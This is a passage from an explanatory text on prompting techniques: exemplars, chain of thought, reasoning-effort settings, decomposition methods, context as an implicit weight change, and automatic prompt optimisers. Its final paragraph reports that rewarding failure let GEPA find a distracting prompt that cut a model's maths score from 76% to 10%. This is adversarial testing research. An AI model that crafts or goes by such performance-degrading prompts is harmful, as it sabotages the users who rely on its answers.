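The two "best result" rows each show the highest score among prompts with different numbers of exemplars, so they slightly favour exemplars. Mathstral still scored almost ten points higher with the bare problem than with solved examples from the dataset. The step-by-step phrase added about two points for Mathstral and Qwen, but 14 for Llama.

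One of Llama's failures shows why the phrase still helped it. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Given only the problem, Llama first answered "16 liters", then calculated 15, but later returned to 16. The 2022 experiments with LaMDA had found that steps written after the answer can't improve it, and the phrase encourages Llama to write the steps first.

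Pushkin and colleagues explain the harm from exemplars as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An exemplar shows the model how to reason, but the model also adapts to its style and format. If the model already writes good solutions, the guidance helps little, but the distraction remains. The last row of the table supports this explanation, because exemplars in the model's own style did little or no harm. However, the experiment doesn't isolate style, because the GSM8K solutions may also be terser than the model's own, and imitating them could lead it to write fewer steps.

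The evidence for Qwen is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text reports a best score of 83.4% with dataset exemplars, about five points below Qwen's score when prompted with the problem alone, but the paper's results table includes a score of 87.6% with four exemplars. That leaves a gap of only one point, which is small enough to be noise.

Qwen with one exemplar is also the extreme case of faulty answer extraction mentioned earlier, where the same solutions scored 3.0% or 86.9% depending on how the answers were extracted. The lower score came from software that searched for a number after four hash signs, the format of GSM8K's own solutions, and found no valid answer in 96.5% of the outputs. Under this rule, Qwen's score rose to 81.1% with 16 exemplars. The extra exemplars had mostly taught it where to put the number rather than improving its reasoning, because the score fell slightly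 over the same range, to 84.5%, when the researchers instead prompted the model to state its final answer as a single number.

Results from three small models on one easy benchmark cannot establish a general trend, and factors other than reasoning skill could explain the differences between the models. But the result agrees with DeepSeek's experience that exemplars lowered R1's scores. It also means that a new method can look better than it is if researchers compare it only with a few-shot prompt that lowers the model's performance.

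### What developers now advise

OpenAI's advice has changed with its models. In *Reasoning best practices*, written for o1, o3 and related models, OpenAI tells developers to avoid chain-of-thought prompts and warns that "think step by step" may not improve performance and can sometimes hinder it. OpenAI also recommends trying a prompt without examples first, and making sure any examples closely match the instructions. It now files this guide under "Legacy APIs".

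OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares a reasoning model to a senior co-worker, who needs only a goal, and an ordinary GPT model to a junior one, who does best with explicit instructions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to describe the result they want and to avoid step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. This advice applies to more than the 2022 phrase, since it also discourages developers from writing out a procedure.

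OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives little advice on prompting the model to reason. Its prompting advice covers when the model should ask questions, how it should write, how much work it should delegate and how thoroughly it should test code. The part on GPT-5.6 tells developers who use "pro mode", which uses more computation on each request, that they don't need to ask the model to "think harder".

*Prompt engineering* still includes a sample prompt for GPT-5.5 that tells the model to plan extensively before it uses a tool. OpenAI introduced a setting for GPT-5.1 that switches off its hidden reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*, OpenAI said that prompts could still push the model towards more careful reasoning in this mode. This fits the results for older models, because asking for steps can help most when the model would otherwise write few.

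OpenAI does not publish the experiments behind most of this advice, so it is best treated as informed experience. The advice is consistent with the independent tests of older reasoning models.

### Effort settings

Developers can now choose how much a model reasons instead of asking it to think in the prompt. OpenAI offers up to seven levels of reasoning effort, depending on the model: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. It suggests "low" for uses such as customer support, and recommends "xhigh" only when a developer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the cost.

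The model also uses fewer tokens on simple tasks within the same level. A response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI hides from the user but bills as output. Some of OpenAI's strongest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, do not allow the "none" level.

Anthropic's Claude has an effort setting too. *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes it as a single control over reasoning, text length and tool use. OpenAI has a separate setting for the length of the visible answer.

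An effort setting may be prompt text. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains that the system prompt for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models includes a line that states low, medium or high effort. At its highest setting, DeepSeek V4 receives an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." The instruction, as reproduced in a programmer's blog post, *what is reasoning*, also tells the model to test its logic against every edge case. This reads like an elaborate version of "Let's think step by step".

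The difference is that training has tied the label to an amount of reasoning. Developers can do this by fine-tuning on examples that pair each label with a chain of suitable length. They can also do it with reinforcement learning, by charging the model for each token it writes. In a simplified form that Raschka suggests for Inkling, an open model from the company Thinking Machines, the reward would be

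reward = correctness − λ(e) × number of tokens,

where e is the effort level in the prompt and λ(e) is the charge per token, which is higher when the effort level is lower. Suppose that 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 85%, a gain of 0.05. With a charge of 0.00001 per token, they cost 0.01 and training favours the longer chain. With a charge of 0.0001, they cost 0.10 and training favours the shorter one. Over many examples, the model comes to write longer chains when the label calls for more effort.

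The label would not have the same effect on a model without this training. DeepSeek trained its effort modes with different length penalties and limits on the amount of text, then combined them in one model. OpenAI has not published how the settings of its GPT-5 models work, but Raschka infers from gpt-oss that they probably also change the system prompt.

Software can switch off Qwen3's reasoning more directly, by starting the model's response with an empty reasoning section so that it goes straight to its answer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra can also work with a token budget. If the model is still reasoning near the limit, the software closes the reasoning section and has the model write an answer.

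### The value of the reasoning itself

The phrase "think step by step" has lost most of its value for reasoning models because they are now trained to write out the steps that a prompt once had to request. The steps themselves are still useful. Effort settings are good evidence for this because they vary the amount of reasoning while the weights and the question stay the same. Raschka reports that gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 gave longer responses and scored better at higher effort, though the improvement levelled off at the top. A smaller model at high effort could sometimes match a larger one at low effort.

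The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as chains of thought get longer. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much text as ordinary models for little gain. They sometimes keep reasoning when a prompt tells them to answer directly, which is another reason to control reasoning with a model setting instead of prompt wording.

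Some of the evidence against long chains is only correlational. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones across several difficult benchmarks. Harder problems lead to both longer chains and more errors, so this doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the mistakes.

There is also a plausible way for length to do harm. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes work by Wu and colleagues that explains the rise and fall by errors accumulating over the steps, and finds that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. A simple illustration, which is not their model, produces both patterns. Suppose a model splits a problem into k steps. Each step carries a small fixed risk of a slip, such as miscopying a number, and a further risk that grows with the square of how much the step attempts at once. The chance that every step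 is right is then roughly

P = exp(−(ak + c/k)),

where a is the risk of a slip and c measures how hard the whole problem is for the model to do in one go. The best number of steps is √(c/a). With a = 0.01, and with c = 1 for a weaker model and 0.25 for a stronger one, the results are:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 36% | 59% | 78% | 82% | 78% | 59% |
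| Stronger model | 77% | 87% | 90% | 88% | 81% | 60% |

The weaker model does best with ten steps and the stronger one with five. Both lose accuracy if they continue far beyond that. Real models can also check and correct earlier steps, which this calculation leaves out. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the loss of accuracy to a limit on how much earlier text a model's attention can handle.

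Reasoning models also gain more on some tasks than on others. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what someone means when the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where further reasoning sometimes led the model away from a correct first answer.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, so the link is more than a correlation. The models also tended to start from the answer options and try to justify one of them. Making them work out an answer before matching it to the options helped them avoid the wrong ones. Instructions about how to reason can therefore still help a reasoning model when they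 correct a specific fault in its approach, even if a general request to think adds nothing.

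## Least-to-most prompting and other ways of splitting a problem

In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the model splits a problem into steps but writes them all in one response, choosing each step as it reaches it. In decomposition prompting, the model or whoever writes the prompt first divides the problem into subproblems, which the model then solves. Most decomposition methods date from 2022 and 2023. They respond partly to a weakness in the first CoT experiments, where PaLM could join the last letters of names longer than those in its exemplars, but became less accurate as the names got longer.

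### The least-to-most algorithm

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set out to fix that weakness. They took the name from a teaching technique in which a student learns a skill through a progressive sequence of prompts. The method works as follows:

1. The software sends the model some exemplars of problems split into easier ones, followed by the new problem. The model replies with a list of subproblems, and the original problem goes at the end of the list.
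2. The software sends exemplars of solved subproblems, followed by the first subproblem on the list, and the model answers it.
3. The software adds that question and answer to the prompt, followed by the next subproblem. It repeats this until the model has answered the original problem.

In symbols, let E be the exemplars, q₁ to qₙ the subproblems and a₁ to aₙ the answers. The model generates each answer from

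p(aᵢ | E, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ),

so every earlier answer is part of the prompt for the next one.

For the last-letter puzzle, the exemplars also show the model how to use those earlier answers. Zhou and colleagues compared least-to-most and CoT prompts that contained the same two lists:

| List in the exemplar | Least-to-most | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| think, machine | The last letters are k and e, giving "ke". | The last letters are k and e, giving "ke". |
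| think, machine, learning | "think, machine" gives "ke". The last letter of "learning" is g. Joining "ke" and g gives "keg". | The last letters are k, e and g, giving "keg". |

The least-to-most exemplar for the longer list starts from "ke" and adds one letter, while the CoT exemplar starts over. The difference is trivial for three words. With 12 words, a model that imitates the CoT exemplar has to join 12 letters at once, while one that imitates the least-to-most exemplar adds one letter at a time to a string it already has.

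### Longer lists and how errors pass down them

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, on 500 lists of each length. An ordinary few-shot prompt without any working scored zero at every length. The other scores, in percent, were:

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
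| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

Increasing the CoT prompt from two exemplars to eight raised its score on 12-word lists to only 38.4%. The eight-exemplar CoT prompt was 573 tokens long, compared with 123 for the two-exemplar least-to-most prompt, so the advantage of least-to-most prompting did not come from a longer prompt.

Least-to-most prompting still loses accuracy as lists get longer, because each prompt takes the earlier answers as given. If the model drops a letter at the fourth word, every later answer will lack that letter too. A simple formula describes the loss. Suppose that a fixed share r of the correct lists stays correct with each additional word. The accuracy on n words is then

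P(n) = P(4) × rⁿ⁻⁴.

Fitting the formula to the scores for 4 and 12 words gives an r of about 97% for least-to-most and 88.5% for CoT. It then predicts 83% and 52% for eight words, close to the measured 83.0% and 50.2%. If the same rates held for 30 words, least-to-most would score about 43% and CoT about 4%. Splitting the problem reduced the risk of error from each additional word, but that risk still compounded as the number of words grew.

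Zhou and colleagues read 20 wrong answers on 12-word lists, and in 19 of them the model had added or dropped a letter while joining letters together. In a shorter list, for example, it joined "dte" and "w" and got "dte". It got a word's last letter wrong in only one of the 20. The method also depends on the model being able to do the individual steps. The older code-davinci-001 scored 19.6% on four-word lists and almost zero on 12-word lists, even with twice as many exemplars.

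### Commands in an artificial language

The most striking result was on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands into sequences of actions, such as "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In SCAN's length split, the test commands need longer sequences than the training commands, and ordinary neural networks do badly.

For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", then translates them in that order. With eight exemplars showing how to split commands and 14 showing how to translate them, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7%. With chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same 14 translation exemplars but no splitting, it scored 16.2%, slightly below the 16.7% it scored with exemplars that showed no reasoning steps.

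The prompt used 14 exemplars, while earlier systems that specialised in SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 examples. But SCAN has only about 20 words and 20 grammar rules, and Zhou and colleagues chose exemplars that covered the meaning of all its commands, so the model only had to combine known rules in new ways. It also wrote repetitions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script expanded afterwards.

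The model got only 13 test commands wrong. In one of them, it correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions of a turn and a run, but when applying "thrice" it wrote nine repetitions instead of 12.

### Word problems and questions about a text

The gains were much smaller on GSM8K's school word problems. Zhou and colleagues used a single exemplar, in which Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more, and the question is how many they have together. The least-to-most version first lists two questions (how many Anna has, and how many they have together) and then answers them, all in one response. The CoT version contains the same working without the list of questions. The scores, in percent, depended on how many steps the expected solution had:

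| Prompt | All problems | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 60.87 | 76.68 | 67.29 | 59.39 | 39.07 |
| Least-to-most | 62.39 | 74.53 | 68.91 | 59.73 | 45.23 |

The overall gain of 1.5 points is small enough to be due to chance. The six-point gain on the longest problems is more persuasive because the method should help on problems longer than the exemplar. Scores fell slightly on two-step problems, which hardly need splitting.

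Even the small overall gain disappeared when the researchers wrote better prompts with several exemplars from GSM8K's training set. CoT then scored 68.61% and least-to-most 68.01%. In an earlier version of the paper, one of the four CoT exemplars mistakenly gave the cost of some drinks ($17) instead of the change the question asked for ($3). With that mistake, CoT scored 62.77%, so least-to-most would have appeared to lead by more than five points. The same wrong answer did not lower the score of the prompt without working, which was 18.65% with the mistake and 17.06% after the correction.

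Least-to-most prompting did better than CoT on DROP, a set of questions about short passages. Many of the questions need arithmetic. On numerical questions, least-to-most scored 73.42% for passages about football, compared with 59.56% for CoT, and 82.45% for the other passages, compared with 74.77%. One passage gives the number of members in several religious groups, and the question is how many more Mormons there were than Muslims. With CoT, the model used the number of Jewish adherents by mistake and calculated 93,000 − 25,000 = 68,000. With least-to-most, it looked up each group separately, found 93,000 and 12,000, and answered 81,000.

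The researchers also examined 20 of the method's failures on DROP. The model answered a subproblem incorrectly in 13 cases and split the question badly in four, once by merely rephrasing it. In the other three, the answer key was wrong.

Least-to-most prompting therefore helps most when a problem is easy to split and is hard mainly because it is long. Anyone can split a list of words, and SCAN's commands split almost like arithmetic expressions. A DROP question about the difference between two numbers splits into looking up each number. In a school word problem, though, the hard part is often deciding what to work out first. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the right subproblems, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. They note that this is unsurprising, because someone who can write those subproblems has essentially solved the problem.

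They also warn that a decomposition prompt rarely works outside the kind of problem it was written for. Exemplars that split math problems into steps do not teach a model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. Someone has to write new exemplars for each kind of question, which makes prompting less convenient.

### Sentences that are harder to split

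Real sentences are less tidy than SCAN's commands. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues extended least-to-most prompting to CFQ, a test of translating English questions into database queries. They identified three obstacles: splitting a sentence requires grammatical analysis, one prompt cannot hold examples of all the relations in the database, and the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the sentence.

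Their method, dynamic least-to-most prompting, changes the algorithm to deal with each of these. The model first parses the sentence into a tree of clauses and phrases, using a series of prompts. Software then picks 4 to 35 exemplars whose trees match parts of this tree. Finally, the model translates a series of increasingly complex sentences instead of isolated phrases. For a long question about films, the first sentence might be "What was directed by M3", where M3 stands for a name.

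This method reached 95% accuracy on CFQ, cutting the best earlier system's error rate by about 45%. It drew its exemplars from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training data. On COGS, a similar test, it scored 99.2%, slightly below the best specialised model's 99.7%. Least-to-most prompting can therefore work on more realistic language, but people had to design the grammatical analysis and the matching rules, so the harness did much of the splitting.

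### Separate prompts for separate skills

In least-to-most prompting, one set of exemplars has to teach the model to solve every subproblem. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave each kind of subproblem its own "handler". A handler can be a prompt with exemplars for that one skill, a further split into smaller tasks, or an ordinary program such as a search engine. A prompt called the decomposer chooses the next subproblem and its handler after seeing the earlier answers, so it does not need to plan the whole split first.

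"Decomposed Prompting" includes a task that requires joining the third letters of several words. GPT-3 had trouble finding the third letter of a word, so the paper splits that step again. One handler prompt lists the letters with their positions, and another picks the letter at position 3. The complete system stayed close to 100% accuracy as the lists grew from three words to five, while CoT and least-to-most prompting did worse. CoT did worse even when its exemplars spelled out the same procedure, so the benefit of separate prompts did not come only from showing the model what to do.

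Khot and colleagues also had a weaker model reverse lists by repeatedly cutting them in half, reversing the short pieces and joining them in the opposite order. They give the number of model calls as O(log n), meaning it grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The number of levels of cutting does grow this way, but the model has to reverse every piece, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to the length.

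Their largest gain on math problems came from adding a handler that extracted the final answer from a chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on MultiArith. The previous text-matching rule searched for the phrase "answer is" and missed solutions that ended differently. Kojima and colleagues had already measured scores almost as high with ordinary CoT exemplars and the same GPT-3 model, so the handler mostly recovered points lost to poor answer extraction and did little to improve reasoning.

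### Plans, programs and search

Asking for a plan in the same response takes much less computation. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. They wanted to reduce missing steps, which had caused errors in 12 of the 100 GSM8K solutions they checked. The new instruction reduced this number to 10, and a longer version that also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results reduced it to 7. Misunderstandings of the problem, the largest group of errors, did not decrease.

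Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.4% to 58.2% with the short instruction and 59.3% with the long one. The long instruction did better on other math datasets, raising the average over six of them from 70.4% to 76.7%. However, the researchers tried several wordings on each dataset and reported the best result. On AQuA, the best wording scored 46.0%, but two similar ones scored 42.9% and 43.7%, so some of the gain probably comes from choosing the wording after seeing the scores.

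Program-of-thoughts prompting separates writing a calculation from performing it. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting* by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), the model writes a short Python program with meaningful variable names, and a Python interpreter runs it. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, but a program can do all 50 in a short loop.

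With Codex, this raised accuracy from 63.1% to 71.6% on GSM8K. The gain was larger on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, where accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. Many of those questions involve numbers in the millions, which models often miscalculate. Chen and colleagues accepted CoT answers that were within 0.1% of the correct value, so rounding cannot explain the gap. When they tested the method without exemplars, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning in the program's comments instead of in code. They prevented this by lowering the probability of the "#" symbol, which begins a comment in Python.

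All of these methods follow a single line of work, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, let the model explore several partial solutions and abandon the bad ones. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player has to combine four numbers into 24 with basic arithmetic. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The search has three rounds, one for each operation:

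1. The model proposes possible next operations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. The model judges three times whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The software keeps the five most promising partial solutions and starts the next round.

GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles this way and 4% with CoT prompting. About 60% of the CoT attempts had already failed after the first operation. CoT reached only 49% even when Yao and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. GPT-3.5 scored 19% with tree of thoughts, so the search needs a model that is reasonably good at proposing and judging moves.

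The puzzle suits the method unusually well, because it has many dead ends and a model can often recognise them early. A simpler form of the search raised GPT-4's score on GSM8K only from 86% to 90%, and its score on StrategyQA by one point.

The methods differ greatly in cost. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the Game of 24 search at about 70 partial solutions, with four model calls for each. The other figures below follow from the procedures described above:

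| Method | What it changes | Model calls for one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | Each answer goes into the next prompt | One to split, then one per subproblem; about 12 for a 12-word list |
| Dynamic least-to-most | Exemplars fit the sentence | Several to analyse the grammar, then one per simpler sentence |
| Decomposed prompting | Each skill has its own prompt or program | About 20 for the third letters of three words |
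| Plan-and-solve | The wording of one instruction | 2, including one to extract the answer |
| Program of thoughts | A program does the arithmetic | Usually 1, plus a run of the program |
| Tree of thoughts | The model explores several partial solutions | About 280 for one Game of 24 puzzle |

Program-of-thoughts prompting gives the largest improvement for the number of calls in this table, since it gained more on GSM8K than plan-and-solve did with no more calls, but it only applies to problems that a program can calculate. The longer searches make sense when a wrong start is likely and checking a partial solution is much easier than finding a complete one.

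### A million steps without an error

Splitting a problem also makes it possible to correct errors before they pass to the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed completely with more.

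Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and a small model without reasoning training, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call gave the model a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the software called the model until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that such replies were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without error.

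Let p be the chance that one reply is right, s the number of steps, and k the lead in votes that an answer needs. If errors are independent and a wrong answer has only one form, the chance of completing every step correctly is

P = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

Suppose that the model makes one error in 1,000 moves, roughly the rate in the experiment. The chances for the 20-disk puzzle are then:

| Lead needed | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes |
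|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no errors | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of one vote means accepting the first reply, so the errors multiply as they did in the last-letter puzzle. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong choice about a thousand times less likely and adds roughly one call per move.

Voting on larger pieces would work much less well. At the same error rate, a reply covering 1,000 moves would be entirely correct 37% of the time, and one covering 10,000 moves about once in 22,000 attempts. Self-consistency, which votes on complete answers, would have almost no correct answers to count in a task this long.

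In practice, errors are not quite independent, since the model makes mistakes at some positions more often than at others. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly by reducing these repeated errors.

The experiment is strong evidence that splitting and voting can make a long procedure reliable. It did not test whether a model could find the procedure, because the researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps. They acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle perfectly. The method would be more useful for tasks whose steps need a language model, such as reading a million documents, but in those tasks it may be harder to tell whether two replies agree.

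### Splitting problems for reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models can do some of this splitting themselves. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a chain of thought as an implicit split and least-to-most prompting as an explicit one. When a model chooses the split, it can adapt to the question, but it may also skip a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies badly framed sub-questions as one of three main ways reasoning goes wrong when a model has to infer hidden rules, such as those of a card game. To address this, it proposes a prompt that tells the model to first identify the cards and their attributes, then work out a rule, then verify it.

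Telling a model to split a problem is therefore different from telling it how. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), which analyses prompts found in software code, counts these as separate techniques. The results for SCAN and the Towers of Hanoi support using a good split that someone already knows. They provide little evidence about a bare instruction to "break the problem into subtasks", which a reasoning model may not need.

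Splitting a problem may also shorten a reasoning model's output. In a single example from *D-CORE* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to use software tools to carry out a user's request. Given the whole request, the model wrote 1,616 tokens of reasoning. When the researchers replaced the request with three subtasks, which the model had produced with the help of a prompt, it wrote 367, 185 and 247 tokens, or 799 in total, and the combined result was correct. *D-CORE* notes that such splits do not always succeed, and goes on to improve them with exemplars and known correct answers.

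Other researchers are training models to split problems instead of relying on prompts, as happened with chains of thought. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to write sub-questions without solving them, and the sub-questions guide a second model's reasoning. If such training works well, general instructions to split a problem will probably become less useful, as "think step by step" did.

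Splitting a question cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports this for questions that combine several facts. People had checked the splits, so bad splits could not be the cause. The splits did help models say that they did not know. Khot and colleagues' question about which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made in shows why this is plausible. To answer it, a model has to know that Mack Rides built the roller coaster and that Mack Rides is German. Asking for the manufacturer separately doesn't teach the model the name, but it can reveal that the name is the missing fact.

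A harness can then send that sub-question to a search engine. Khot and colleagues did this for three sets of questions. With Codex, searching for each sub-question rather than the whole question gave better answers on two of the sets and about equally good ones on the third.

For current models, the best reasons to split a task in the harness are practical. One step may need a tool or document that the others do not, or the task may be so long that even rare errors add up. Suppose Harbour Cycles wants to check a season's 2,000 rentals against its price list. Every rental needs the same steps, so the harness can send each one to the model separately, ask again where two replies disagree, and use a program to compute the total. But if a customer asks how her family could spend less on a week of cycling, there is no fixed set of steps to follow, and a reasoning model will probably find better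 ones than the shop could list in advance.

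## Changing the prompt compared with changing the weights

Training increasingly produces behaviour that used to come from prompts. Reasoning models write chains of thought without being asked, and some developers now train models to split problems into parts. If either method can produce the same behaviour, a prompt edit and a weight update may be more similar than they seem. For a single input, a formula can convert one into the other.

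### Context as a temporary weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived this formula for one layer of a transformer. There, the attention heads pass their output to a small network, which first multiplies that output by a weight matrix, W.

Let a be the network's input for the current token when some piece of context, such as a set of exemplars, is missing. Adding the context shifts this input to a + d, so the multiplication gives W(a + d). To get the same result without the context, someone would have to add a matrix M to the weights such that

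(W + M)a = W(a + d), which means that Ma = Wd.

The matrix M = W d aᵀ / |a|² does this, because aᵀa = |a|² and the two cancel. Therefore

W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / |a|²) a.

The added matrix has rank one, so multiplying any vector by it gives a multiple of Wd. It has no effect on inputs at right angles to a. Dherin and colleagues prove that this matrix is the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

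If W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), then the result with the context is (1, 1). The formula gives an M with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + M has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying W + M by a also gives (1, 1).

Suppose the next token's input is (0, 1) and the same context shifts it by (1, 0), again to (1, 1). The old M turns (0, 1) into zero, so the patched weights return (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). This token needs a different M, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The equivalent weight change therefore depends on the current input. The computer never makes this change, so W stays the same. Without the context, d and M are both zero.

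Dherin and colleagues checked the full version of the formula in a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. The two calculations differed by about a millionth. They also looked for one fixed patch that could replace a context on every input, by finding the best compromise among the patches for up to 100 sample inputs. In a one-layer model, using more samples brought the patched model's outputs on new inputs closer to the outputs produced with the context. A fixed patch is a real weight update, but it only approximates the prompt's effect.

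The formula holds for any context and even for an untrained network, so it can't explain why a model learns from some prompts and not others. A more informative result is that the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples, though that experiment also used only the straight-line task. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula but leaves models trained on language to future work.

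### Searching for a better prompt

Software can also optimise a prompt against a score, as training does with weights. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way weights can, so prompt optimisers propose new wordings and test them.

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) gave a language model inputs with their correct outputs and had it propose many instructions that could connect them. Software then scored the proposals and kept the best. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting, 2023) gave a model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asked it for a better one. One prompt it produced for GSM8K was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

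A bare score says little about what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gave the model that rewrites the prompt a record of the failures as well. Their method starts with a simple prompt, a set of tasks and a limit on the number of runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. It then works as follows:

1. The software picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
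2. It runs the prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what caused the failures, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The software runs the revision on the same few tasks. If the score improves, it tests the revision on a separate set of tasks and adds it to the pool.
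5. When the runs are used up, it returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

The choice of which prompt to revise has a large effect. Suppose a model solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 with one prompt, and only task 4 with another. Always revising the prompt with the best average would ignore the second prompt and whatever in it helps with task 4. GEPA keeps each prompt that has the top score on at least one task, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It then chooses among the remaining prompts at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score of Qwen3 8B by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the software always revised the current best prompt.

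One of the starting prompts only told the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the first documents found. GEPA's version told it to search for what those documents lacked. For example, if they gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, which changes the weights. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark. The scores for Qwen3 8B were:

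| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Runs for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
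| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average score was about six points higher than GRPO's, with roughly a sixth of the runs. Nearly all of that lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to search for documents and a written strategy can help a lot. On the other four benchmarks, GEPA's average lead was less than one point. GRPO scored six points higher on AIME 2025, but that is only about two of the test's 30 problems.

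Prompts developed for one model can also be used with another, which is generally not possible with weight updates. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.0 with the original prompts, 62.0 with prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B, and 65.2 with prompts developed for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

The same search can also find harmful prompts. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded failure, GEPA found a prompt that cut GPT-5 mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%. The prompt surrounded the formatting instruction with trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in, so the drop doesn't show that it had become worse at mathematics.

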